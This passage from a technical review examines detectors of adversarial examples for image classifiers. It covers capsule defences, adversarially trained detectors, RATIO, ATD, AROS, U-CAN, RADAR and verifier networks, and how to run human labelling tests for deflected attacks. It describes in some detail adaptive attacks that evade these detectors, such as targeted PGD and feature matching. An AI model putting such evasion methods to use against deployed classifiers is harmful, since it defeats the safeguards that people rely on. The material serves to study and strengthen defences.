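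The 69.7% may not be a share of all the accepted images. Qin writes in one place that the percentages are of "uniformly labeled images", which could mean that they leave out images on which the five people disagreed. But the chapter concludes that people unanimously gave the target label to 70% of all accepted black-box attacks. If the images with disagreement were left out, the true share of deflected attacks is lower than 69.7%, because the total is missing attacked digits that people found ambiguous.

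The study also covers only successful attacks. At most 37% of black-box attempts produced the target label, so deflected attacks can make up at most about 26% of all attempts. If people gave the target label to 69.7% of the accepted images, attacks that fooled the system but not people make up at most about 11% of all attempts, which is a fairly good result for the defence against a black-box attacker.

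A smaller share of white-box attackers' accepted images looked like the target class, so access to the parameters helped them find changes that passed all three tests without redrawing the digit. But the argument for deflection should hold for any attacker. If passing the tests required an image of the target digit, knowing the parameters would help an attacker find such an image, but it wouldn't let them pass with the original digit intact.

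The study also can't separate the effect of the three tests from that of the capsule classifier. Attacks that only have to fool a capsule network may already look more like their targets than attacks on a convolutional one. The designers could have asked people to label images that fooled the capsule classifier but failed the tests. If those images looked like the target class less often than the images that passed, the tests would have contributed to the deflection.

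There was no human study on CIFAR-10. Qin shows one selected attack for each class with a budget of 25/255, about three times the 8/255 used to measure the undetected rate. The selected images have features of their target classes, such as a frog or a truck. But Qin acknowledges that attacked CIFAR-10 images don't consistently look like their targets, although they are far harder to identify than clean images. The 28.9% of attacks that went undetected at 8/255 should therefore count as failures of the defence until people have labelled them.

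### Comparing the claim with robust classifiers

Tramèr did not include this defence among the 14 whose claims he checked, but the same calculation works. On CIFAR-10, the false-positive rate was 5%, the undetected rate was 28.9% and the classifier mislabelled 7.4% of clean images. Robust accuracy with detection, if the attack was the strongest possible, is therefore at least

1 − (0.05 + 0.289 + 0.074) = 58.7%

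A claim of about 59% at 8/255 implies a classifier with about 59% robust accuracy at 4/255, because the theorem turns a detector into a classifier at half the budget. Tramèr (2022) gives about 79% for the best classifier at that budget, so the claim is not implausible on this test, unlike those for 12 of the 14 detectors. It is also modest by current standards, since the classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues reaches 73.7% at 8/255 without rejecting any inputs.

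Even 59% is probably too high, because the attacks were targeted. A targeted attack succeeds only if the system accepts the image with the chosen wrong label, whereas any accepted wrong label counts against robust accuracy. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong labels, and the system is robust on that image only if the attacker cannot reach any of them. If each target had a 28.9% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who tried all nine would succeed on 95% of images. In practice, success is not independent, because some images are easy to attack with any target and others are hard, so the attacker's true success rate should be below 95%.

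In the 2019 results, when the attacker accepted any wrong label, the capsule network's undetected rate rose from 29.8% to 75.5% on clothing and from 79.2% to 97.5% on house numbers, but only from 33.7% to 37.9% on handwritten digits. If the undetected rate on CIFAR-10 rose as much as it did on clothing, the same calculation would give a robust accuracy of only about 13%.

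## Training detectors against attack

The capsule defences use a decoder to tie a network's internal representation to a picture. Adversarial training is another way to pursue that goal. The designer attacks the network throughout training, until small changes to an image no longer move its representation far. An attacker who needs to move the representation far must then make a large change to the image, which people may be able to see.

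### Why attacks during training change what a network treats as similar

Ordinary training lowers the classifier's loss on each clean image x. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst image z within the budget:

minimise over f the average of max L(f(z), y), with z within distance ε of x

PGD finds an approximate z for each training image, and the designer updates the network to label it correctly.

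Suppose two classes differ by 0.5 in one strong feature, such as the brightness of a stroke, and by 0.02 in each of 3,000 weak features. Ordinary training rewards a network for using all of them, because the weak features are very reliable together. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.03 can reverse every weak feature but not the strong one. Under adversarial training, relying on the weak features raises the loss, so the network learns to use the stroke. To change the label, the attacker now has to alter the stroke's brightness by about 0.25, which people can see.

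The example assumes that strong features are the ones people use. The training objective doesn't ensure this, so only experiments can show whether a robust network's measure of similarity is close to ours.

The early evidence was encouraging. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar, Engstrom and colleagues found that the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels followed edges and other features that people notice in adversarially trained networks, but looked like noise in ordinary ones. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran generated images, filled in missing parts and sharpened blurred pictures by changing the input to raise a class score. Engstrom and colleagues used a robust network's representation to visualise and edit individual features of an image. A targeted attacker also changes the input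 to raise a class score, but for a wrong class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) notes that on an ordinary classifier this procedure produces imperceptible and meaningless changes.

Most of this evidence consists of pictures that the researchers judged themselves. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) objected to this and called for tests with human subjects.

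Later work has tried to explain the effect. According to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), gradients look meaningful when a network is less sensitive to changes that lead away from natural images than to changes that lead from one natural image to another. The resemblance to human perception peaks at an intermediate level of robustness, so more adversarial training can reduce it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes that small attacks succeed because the set of images a network accepts as showing a given thing has far too many dimensions, and so passes close to almost any image. As this hypothesis predicts, the set had fewer dimensions in more robust networks, and random images lay further from it.

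### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained the detectors themselves against attack. Each class k has its own detector h_k. The dog detector, for example, learns to give high scores to clean photographs of dogs. It also learns to give low scores to photographs of everything else, even after an attack has raised their dog scores as far as the budget allows. If L is the detector's loss, with 1 meaning "a real member of class k", the training objective is

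minimise over h_k: average over other classes of max L(h_k(x + δ), 0) + average over class k of L(h_k(x), 1)

where the maximum covers every change δ within the budget. The training is asymmetrical because it attacks only the images from other classes.

A real attacker must also make the classifier output k. Yin and colleagues dropped that condition, so the attack used in training has more freedom than a real one. A detector with a low loss on this harder task must also have a low loss on the original one.

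They built two systems from the detectors:

- The integrated classifier gets a label k from an ordinary network and rejects the image if h_k(x) is below a threshold.
- The generative classifier outputs the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold.

The training resembles that of a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, except that here PGD makes the images. Yin and colleagues wrote that inputs which cause confident predictions in their models have meanings people can understand. When they maximised a detector's score without a budget, they got recognisable images of its class. Tramèr and colleagues initially believed this defence would withstand their attacks.

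The weakness was in the original evaluation. Yin and colleagues first tried the extra-class formula of Carlini and Wagner, but their search got stuck, with the image switching between right and wrong labels while the detectors kept rejecting it. They then used an attack that first fools the classifier, then raises the highest detector score among all the wrong classes. Suppose the threshold for acceptance is 4 and the classifier labels a cat as a dog. If the dog detector's score is 1 and the truck detector's is 3, the attack raises the truck score, although the integrated system checks only the dog score. Against the generative classifier, the attack could raise every detector's score by the same amount and leave the label unchanged.

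Tramèr and colleagues targeted each of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 in turn, running 100 steps of PGD per class and keeping the best result. Against the integrated classifier, they first changed the image until the network output the target class by a small margin, then used the remaining steps to raise that class's detector score. The table gives robust accuracy with detection at a budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%.

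| System | Original attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Generative classifier | 55% | 37% |

Even 37% is lower than an ordinary adversarially trained classifier achieves without a detector. These figures are probably close to the true ones, because extra steps and restarts improved this attack by only one point.

### Recognisable at the maximum, wrong at the threshold

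The recognisable images and the low robust accuracy are compatible because the two results come from different images. An unbounded attack raises the score as far as it can, whereas a bounded attack only has to push it past the threshold.

Suppose typical dog photographs score 10 and the least typical ones score 4. A threshold that accepts nearly all dogs must be about 4. An attacker who starts from a cat with a score of −3 only needs to raise the score to 4, and the resulting image may still show a cat, even though an unbounded attack that raises the score to 20 may well produce an image of a dog. The defence requires every accepted image near the cat to look like a dog, and the appearance of the highest-scoring image is not evidence that they all do.

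The generative classifier probably did better because its attacker has to raise the wrong class's score above both the correct class's score and the threshold. The integrated classifier never uses the correct class's detector, and the ordinary network that chooses its label is easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that training never taught the correct class's detector to keep its score high on attacked images. They suggest training all the detectors on each attacked image.

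Tramèr and colleagues did not have people label the successful attacks, so some could have been deflected. But deflection is unlikely to account for much of the 89% failure rate. When Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a far more robust classifier with the same budget, about 7% of all test images lost their recognisable class.

### Teaching a network to stay undecided

Adversarial training on familiar classes doesn't teach a network what to do with other images, and such networks often label them with high confidence. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, proposed RATIO, which adds attacked unfamiliar images to the training:

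minimise over f: average over familiar images of max L(f(z), y) + λ · average over unfamiliar images of max L(f(z), 1/K)

Here K is the number of classes, and 1/K stands for equal probability on all of them. The first maximum is over images within Euclidean distance ε_i of each familiar image, and the second is over images within ε_o of each unfamiliar one. The second term trains the network to spread probability evenly across the classes for an unfamiliar image and everything close to it. The detector can then reject any image whose highest class probability is low.

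For CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar training images came from a collection of 80 million small photographs, and ε_o was 1. Augustin and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, using five restarts for each of its gradient-based attacks. The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent, for a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The last column, also in percent, is for an attack on the unfamiliar images with a budget of 1. Here RATIO uses an ε_i of 0.25, and adversarial training uses 0.5.

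| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| With clean unfamiliar images | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| With attacked unfamiliar images | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| With attacked familiar images | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 |
| RATIO, with both attacked | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |

When only the unfamiliar images were attacked during training, the network still classified 52.3% of familiar images correctly under attack. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to ignore spurious features in general, including those in familiar images. RATIO was much weaker on CIFAR-100. With the same ε_i, its AUROC under attack was 54.5%, little better than guessing.

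They also used the network to make visual counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to look for the network to assign it a given class. For an image x and a target class t, the counterfactual is the image within a fixed budget of x that gets the highest probability for t. Finding it is mathematically a targeted attack. The search produced noise with near-certain confidence on an ordinary network, but produced features of the target class on RATIO. RATIO differed most from plain adversarial training when the search started from an unfamiliar image. The adversarially trained network could then become confident without any recognisable features, while RATIO typically became confident only once they had appeared.

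Like the class images of Yin and colleagues, a counterfactual is the highest-scoring image within the budget, and many other images may pass the threshold. The accuracy figures show that RATIO doesn't always force a meaningful change. After a Euclidean change of at most 0.5, it mislabelled about a quarter of the photographs it had first labelled correctly. Spread evenly over a small colour image, that change is 2.3 steps out of 255 per value, too little to alter what most photographs show.

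### Attacking the detection score itself

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) tested earlier defences with a budget of 8/255. It ran PGD directly on each detector's score, making familiar images look unfamiliar and unfamiliar ones familiar.

Many earlier tests were easier to pass. Tests of ALOE, which uses RATIO's objective with the maximum-change norm, allowed changes of only 1/255. Tests of OSAD, which adds denoising layers and an image-reconstruction task to adversarial training, attacked the classifier and not the detector. An attack on the classifier left OSAD's AUROC at 81%, but an attack on the detection score lowered it to 54%.

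The table gives some CIFAR-10 results as AUROC percentages, averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets. OpenMax is a version of softmax recalibrated to allow for unknown classes. HAT is a form of adversarial training that loses less accuracy on clean inputs.

| Defence and score | No attack | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
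| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| ALOE, maximum softmax probability | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ATD, the new method | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

When the attack altered both familiar and unfamiliar images, all 26 earlier combinations of defence and score did worse than random guessing on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This test is severe because the attacker can move the two groups towards each other, which roughly doubles the budget. When the attack altered only the familiar images, nine of the 26 stayed above 50% on CIFAR-10. The attacks on the earlier defences used only ten steps, so a longer search might have lowered their scores further.

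RATIO was not among the networks tested, so these results do not refute its figures. But a limit of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74, well beyond the distance of 1 used in RATIO's training, so its AUROC of 84.3% would probably be lower under such an attack.

ATD, short for adversarially trained discriminator, starts from a network trained with HAT and removes its last layer. This leaves an encoder h that turns an image into a representation. A generator G produces fake representations from random numbers u, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a representation comes from a familiar image. The discriminator maximises the following sum, and the generator minimises it:

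average over familiar images of log min D(h(x′)) + α · average over unfamiliar images of log(1 − max D(h(x′))) + (1 − α) · average over u of log(1 − D(G(u)))

In the first two terms, x′ is any image within the budget of the original. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set α to 0.5 and used photographs of food as the real unfamiliar images. The generator is meant to cover other kinds of unfamiliar input. The researchers attacked ATD with 100 steps of PGD and with attacks transferred from seven other detectors, which never lowered its AUROC below 86%.

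Training a detector against attack is of little use if small changes to the image can still move the representation it takes as input. With both kinds of image attacked, replacing the robust HAT encoder with an ordinary one reduced the AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9%. Keeping the HAT encoder but training the discriminator without attacks reduced it only to 51.1%.

The 69.3% average was also partly due to easy comparisons, since the unfamiliar collections included handwritten digits, which look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2025) later tested ATD with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set. ATD's AUROC under attack was 37.1%, so it too did worse than guessing on this harder pair.

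Later papers report improvements. *HALO* (2025) outperformed ATD at all reasonable attack strengths, and its results levelled off after about 40 attack steps. Transferred attacks and an attack without gradients were somewhat less effective than the white-box attack, as expected if the gradients are useful. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) tests a detector with PGD in both directions. Adding more noise to the detector's inputs raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy.

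### AROS and stable representations

Mirzaei and Mathis proposed AROS, which tries to cancel the attacker's change after it has reached the representation. It works as follows:

1. Adversarially train a classifier on familiar images and keep its inner layers as an encoder.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's representations. Sample points where its density is below 0.001, and use them as fake unfamiliar examples.
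3. Pass each representation z through a layer that moves it for a fixed time according to the equation dz/dt = q(z).
4. Feed the result to a final layer that outputs the probability that the image is unfamiliar.

Training should make familiar and unfamiliar representations settle at separate stable points. At a stable point, q(z) is zero and small displacements shrink over time. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of q. A point is stable if every diagonal entry of J is negative and larger in size than the sum of the sizes of the other entries in its row. The loss encourages these conditions:

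cross-entropy + γ₁‖q(z)‖² + γ₂ exp(Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ) + γ₃ exp(Σᵢ (−|Jᵢᵢ| + Σ_{j≠i} |Jᵢⱼ|))

Mirzaei and Mathis set γ₁ to 1 and the other two weights to 0.05. The formula in their paper has a minus sign before the sum in the third term. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because it would reward positive diagonal entries, the opposite of what stability requires.

The attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar images had a budget of 8/255. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one. Adaptive AutoAttack is a version of AutoAttack that adjusts its search to the defence.

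| Attack | ATD | AROS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 88.2 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 37.1 | 80.1 |
| AutoAttack | 36.2 | 78.9 |
| Adaptive AutoAttack | 34.8 | 76.4 |

When the two collections were swapped, PGD lowered AROS's score from 74.3% to 67.0%. Over 15 pairs of collections, including ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, its average score fell from 82.0% to 74.0%.

The stability theory does not guarantee these results. It applies to small displacements of the representation but does not specify how small they must be. To apply it, the designer also needs to know how far a change of 8/255 in the pixels can move the representation. In addition, the loss encourages stability only at the training points.

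One of the paper's experiments gives a stronger reason for doubt. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the adversarially trained encoder with an ordinary one, the AUROC was 90.1% without an attack and 56.7% under PGD. In an ordinary network, feature matching within 8/255 usually succeeds, and even stable later layers cannot undo it. If an attacker used it to swap the representations of familiar and unfamiliar images, the AUROC should fall to about 10%. PGD on the final score therefore probably missed attacks that feature matching would have found.

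The complete version of AROS may not fall nearly as far, because its robust encoder produces representations that are harder to copy. Still, 76.4% is best treated as an upper limit until someone runs a strong matching attack. The comparison with other methods also needs care, because the results for ALOE and ATD on two of the unfamiliar collections are identical whether CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is the familiar set, which is almost certainly a copying error.

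Even if the AUROC is accurate, it makes AROS look more useful than it is. When AROS had to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, at a threshold that identifies 95% of positives, its false-positive rate was 39.3% without an attack and 45.2% under PGD.

### A detector trained only on clean images

Training on attacks takes a lot of computation, so some designers still try to avoid it. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) present U-CAN, which attaches small networks to a classifier's inner layers. It trains these networks on clean images to bring representations of the same class together and keep a margin between classes, so that a small perturbation should stand out. An existing detector then takes the new representations as input. The best version used Deep Neural Rejection, which trains simple classifiers on several layers and combines their outputs.

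Mizrahi and colleagues report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that are flagged). The average score was 90.1% against PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, none of which was adapted to the detector. It fell to 70.0% under an adaptive attack that moves the image's internal representations towards those of clean images from the nearest wrong class.

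If half the test images are attacks, an F1 score of 70% is only slightly better than the 66.7% a detector would get by flagging every image. Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score for each attack, so it is hard for a detector to score much lower than that. Four of U-CAN's nine adaptive results were within 0.3 points of 66.7%, so in those cases it was probably doing no better than flagging every image. Plain Deep k-Nearest Neighbors averaged 71.2% under the same attack, slightly more than U-CAN.

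The attack came from earlier work on nearest-neighbour detectors and does not follow the gradient of Deep Neural Rejection's own score. An attack designed for the complete system could do even better. Mizrahi and colleagues measured only detection and did not check whether the images that evaded it still showed their original class.

### Detectors trained on adaptive attacks

Lapid and colleagues' method, RADAR, keeps the classifier fixed and trains the detector on attacks that fool both. They applied it to the 18 simple detectors that selective and orthogonal descent had mostly defeated. At a budget of 16/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, at most 6% of attacks then succeeded on CIFAR-10, and none succeeded on house numbers or a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

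The attack probably failed for reasons other than the detectors' strength. Its success rate rose with smaller budgets, reaching 17% in some tests, whereas a working attack does at least as well with a larger budget. The detectors may have learned to recognise the large changes that this attack makes.

Tramèr's theorem supports the same conclusion. The ResNet-50 detector on CIFAR-10 had an undetected rate of 0%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a clean error of 6.6%, which together imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 88% at 16/255. The theorem then implies a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255, whereas the classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues reaches 73.7%.

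Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, made more modest claims in November 2026. Their system has a fixed classifier f and a second network g, the verifier, which starts as a copy of f. For each training image with correct label y, PGD searches within 8/255 for an image x′ that minimises

L(f(x′), t) − L(g(x′), y) + 0.05 · G(x′, t)

The first term makes the classifier output a wrong class t, and the second makes the verifier stop giving the correct label. G measures how far x′ is from the "activation signature" of class t, a pattern of up to 256 inner activations that distinguishes real members of the class from attacked images. The verifier then learns to give x′ its original label. After training, the system no longer needs the signatures. It rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label too little probability.

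Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the classifier and verifier together. For each test, they kept 1,000 images that the classifier gave the target label. The table shows the percentage of these images that the detector accepted, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. PGD was the only attack used in training. APGD is AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
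|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| APGD, 8/255 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 51.2 |
| AutoAttack, then PGD, 8/255 | 57.1 | 56.0 | 51.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner, Euclidean 3.0 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 37.6 |

Four simpler detectors, including the energy score and a simplified Mahalanobis distance, accepted about 97% or more of the attacks designed to fool them. The verifier improves on them but still accepts more than half of the attacks in the norm it trained on.

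The first three rows agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all three attacks follow similar gradients under the same limit on changes to the image. The Carlini–Wagner attack works differently and has a different limit, a Euclidean distance of 3.0. On a 32-by-32 image, that is well beyond the 1.74 that a change of 8/255 allows. STL-10 photographs are originally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size 8/255 allows a distance of 5.2. That may be why the attack did so much worse on them.

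The signatures are the part of the design closest to latent-space similarity, and they made detection worse. Removing them lowered the share of accepted PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 51.1%, but it also lowered the verifier's accuracy on clean images. Removing the training on attacks raised the share of accepted attacks to 99.8%.

On CIFAR-10, the PGD results imply that robust accuracy with detection is roughly 34% to 42%, and an attacker who tried every wrong class would lower it further. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 46% in 2017 without rejecting any inputs.

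Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not study what the accepted images show. The verifier is an adversarially trained network, so an attacker who has to raise the verifier's probability for the target class may add visible features of that class, especially at a Euclidean distance of 3.0. Some of the 95.6% could therefore be deflected attacks, but people would have to label the images to determine how many.

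## Judging whether the surviving changes are meaningful to people

To find out how many accepted attacks now show something else, a tester has to ask people. For the capsule defence, outsiders labelled attacked images of house numbers, but for most other defences the designers judged a few pictures themselves or reported no check.

### Setting up a human test

The tester shows people five groups of images:

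- Accepted attacks, which the classifier mislabelled and the detector let through. Any deflected attacks are in this group.
- Rejected attacks, which fooled the classifier but not the detector. If people see the target class in these just as often, the detector did not cause the change.
- Attacks on an ordinary network with no detector, made within the same budget. These reveal whether any attack of that size alters what people see.
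- Clean images with random noise of the same size as the attack's change. These separate the effect of the attack's pattern from the effect of its size.
- Clean images without any change. These show how often people recognise the pictures at all.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes how to match random noise to the size of an attack. For each attacked image, the tester draws random noise, scales it to the same Euclidean length as the attack's change, and adds it to the clean original. Clipping the result to valid colour values shortens the noise, so the control is, if anything, a smaller change than the attack.

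People should see one image at a time and choose from the full list of classes or press "cannot tell". Borji included that button because people forced to choose will sometimes guess correctly, and the tester would mistake those guesses for recognition. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, offered only two labels but asked participants to mark each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing, which also helps separate guesses from recognition.

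No participant should see two versions of the same photograph, because someone who remembers the clean version will recognise it under the noise. Borji also uses the clean images to check attention, discarding anyone who labels too few of them correctly. The threshold for CIFAR-10 is 55% because the photographs are so small. Reznik and colleagues included five unmistakable photographs and repeated 30 images at the end to check each person's consistency. They excluded 4 of 64 participants and collected ten judgements per image.

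Even attentive people sometimes press the wrong button. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured this by mixing in pictures of a blue circle or triangle. A simple correction assumes that a person answers at random on a share g of the trials. With nine choices, the observed rate of an answer is then

p = (1 − g) · q + g/9

where q is the rate without lapses. If g is 10% and people chose the target 55% of the time, q is about 60%.

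Gaziv and colleagues showed each image for a fifth of a second, but a test of deflection should have no time limit, because an image that looks like a dog only at a glance has not become a picture of a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when they had to answer quickly.

The tester also fixes a rule for combining people's answers before seeing any of them. For example, an image might count as showing whatever at least three of five people chose. The tester then counts how many images show the original class, how many show the target class and how many show neither.

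### Relabelling the 200 accepted attacks

In the earlier example, the system accepted but mislabeled 200 of 1,000 attacked images. Suppose the attack was targeted, and people who label those 200 images see the target class in 120, the original class in 50 and nothing clear in 30.

The 120 are deflected attacks, such as an image of a cat that people now also see as a dog, and should not count against the defence.

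The 50 are clear failures because people still see a cat, but the system accepts the image as a dog. These failures, 5% of all attempts, show that the detector does not always force a meaningful change.

The 30 images that show nothing clear are failures of another kind. No label is right for them, so the system should have rejected them. The attacker made the cat unrecognizable but did not have to make the image look like a dog. A designer could exclude these images from the failures when claiming only that attackers can't leave the picture intact, but not when claiming that the detector deflects attacks.

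After relabelling, the failure rate is 5% or 8%, depending on the claim. The system deflected 60% of accepted attacks, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points for a sample of 200.

Small choices in the test can move that share by more than the margin. Dropping the 30 unclear images raises it to 71%. If people can choose only between the original class and the target, they will probably split the unclear images about evenly, which would raise the share to 67.5%.

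Comparing the groups shows what caused the changes. The percentages below are invented, except those in the first row. For clean and noisy images, "target" means the class the attacker chose for the same photograph.

| Images | Target | Original | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted attacks | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Rejected attacks | 25 | 60 | 15 |
| Attacks on an ordinary network | 2 | 90 | 8 |
| Noise of equal size | 1 | 90 | 9 |
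| Clean images | 1 | 92 | 7 |

The tester could conclude from these results that attackers have to change what people see in an image to beat this system, because attacks of the same size on an ordinary network leave the cat visible. The detector is partly responsible, since people see the target much more often in the images it accepted than in those it rejected. About half of the unclear images may have been unclear before the attack.

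The tester should also show people the attacked images that kept their original label, since some of those labels may no longer be right.

### Noise that leaves the object visible

A change can be easy to see without altering what the image shows. Designers sometimes treat any visible change as a defeat for the attacker, as a 2026 study of stateful detection illustrates. A black-box attacker usually has to submit thousands of slightly different versions of one image to learn how the classifier responds, and a stateful detector looks for these near-copies in the sequence of inputs.

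Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, built such a detector with two stages. The first compares small random pieces of each image with pieces of earlier ones. The second tests whether the classifier's probabilities for a group of similar images drift over time, as they do when an attacker uses each answer to choose the next input. This second test prevents the detector from flagging harmless near-copies, such as frames from a security camera.

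Lee, Fang and Chang tested the first stage against OARS, an adaptive attack that measures how much random noise it takes for the detector to treat two inputs as unrelated, then adds that much noise to its inputs. Their discussion says that OARS did produce adversarial examples, but only with so much noise that it "defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack". Their results table, however, gives a success rate of 0% within 50,000 inputs on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The appearance of the images matters only if the discussion is right, because that would mean the attack succeeded and they discounted it for its visible noise.

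They report no human test, but the noise was probably too weak to stop a person from seeing a grainy picture of the original object. On ImageNet, one version of the attack needed noise spread evenly between −17.9 and 17.9, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255, which has a Euclidean length of about 16 over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people still recognise objects in images of this size under random noise of length up to 30. On CIFAR-10 the range was −13.7 to 13.7, which gives a length of about 1.7, almost the same as changing every value by the standard budget of 8/255. These figures are not conclusive, because the final attacked image may differ from its original by more than the noise in any single input.

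The 0% success rate is not strong evidence for the defence either. The same attacks on Blacklight, an older stateful detector, also failed every time on CIFAR-10 but succeeded on 35% and 55% of ImageNet images. Each test used only 20 images per dataset. The attacks needed 20,000 to 35,000 inputs even without a defence, so the limit of 50,000 left little room for a slower attack.

### Images that dissolve while the label stays

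Borji studied a change that is both visible and destructive. An ordinary attacker makes a small change that alters the label. Borji's attack makes a large change that preserves it:

find x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

Each step lowers the classifier's loss for the correct label y. If the image comes closer to the original than ε, the attack pushes it back out, the reverse of the projection in PGD. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 kept the original label for every image, with nearly 100% confidence, even at a Euclidean distance of 16, where the photographs had become coloured noise.

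Borji mainly used other networks in place of people to measure how recognisable the images were. One was VGG-11, trained separately on the same photographs. Another was given only the edges in each image. Borji then collected 260 judgements from five people in a small pilot study. The table gives the percentage of images that people and VGG-11 labelled correctly, for the attack and for random noise of equal size.

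| Euclidean distance | People, attack | People, noise | VGG-11, attack | VGG-11, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 85 | 93 | 93 |
| 2.5 | 88 | 81 | 96.5 | 54 |
| 5 | 63 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| 8 | 37 | 44 | 64 | 15 |
| 16 | 8 | 5 | 48.5 | 14.5 |

At a distance of 16, people pressed "cannot tell" for 83% of the attacked images. The gap between people's 8% and the attacked network's 100% is far too large for the small sample to explain. The other comparisons are much less certain, because most of the figures for the attack come from fewer than 20 judgements. At a distance of 5, for example, the 95% confidence interval for people's accuracy on attacked images runs from 42% to 84%.

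Borji concludes from the networks' results that the attack preserves more recognisable content than equal noise does, but acknowledges that the pilot is too small to confirm this. The pilot casts doubt on VGG-11 as a substitute for people. At a distance of 16, VGG-11 recognised six times as many attacked images as people did. At a distance of 8, it recognised 15% of the noisy images, while people recognised 44%. VGG-11 probably shares some features with the attacked network that people don't use, and it handles random noise worse than people do.

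On CIFAR-10, CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, also recognised attacked images more often than noisy ones. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, it recognised the noisy images more often. At a distance of 100, it recognised 61% of the noisy images and 33% of the attacked ones.

The energy score and the maximum softmax probability flagged none of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance to the class means flagged all of them, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Borji then added that distance, d(x′), to the attack's objective:

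minimise L(x′, y) + λ · d(x′), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ ε

With the penalty λ set to 0.001, the attacked images were a distance of about 12 from their originals. Detection fell from 100% to 0%, and the classifier still gave every image its original label. A second detector, fitted to separate data, also accepted every image. The attack began to fail only when the penalty was much larger, with the classifier keeping the original label for 77% of images at λ = 0.05 and 11% at λ = 1. The result at λ = 0.001 was the same on an adversarially trained network.

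The detector therefore accepted images whose representations were typical of a class but in which people could probably recognise nothing. In the pilot, people recognised only 9% of images at that distance, although those images came from the attack without the penalty. The experiment shows that a typical representation doesn't guarantee a recognisable object. If an attacker can make large changes, the accepted image may show neither the original class nor the target. This doesn't refute claims about small budgets, because a distance of 12 is about seven times what a budget of 8/255 allows on these photographs.

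### Whether software can replace the raters

Attacks on adversarially trained networks often produce recognisable features, so such a network might be a better substitute for people than VGG-11. Reznik and colleagues tested how well four of these networks match human judgement. They searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, to produce pictures that two of the networks labelled differently, both with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures.

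Each network agreed with individual participants 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants did so 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design forced the average over all four networks to be about 50%, because the two networks always gave different labels and each person had to choose one of them, so exactly one network agreed with the person each time. None of the four matched people better than its rivals did, but this does not show that robust networks in general do no better than chance.

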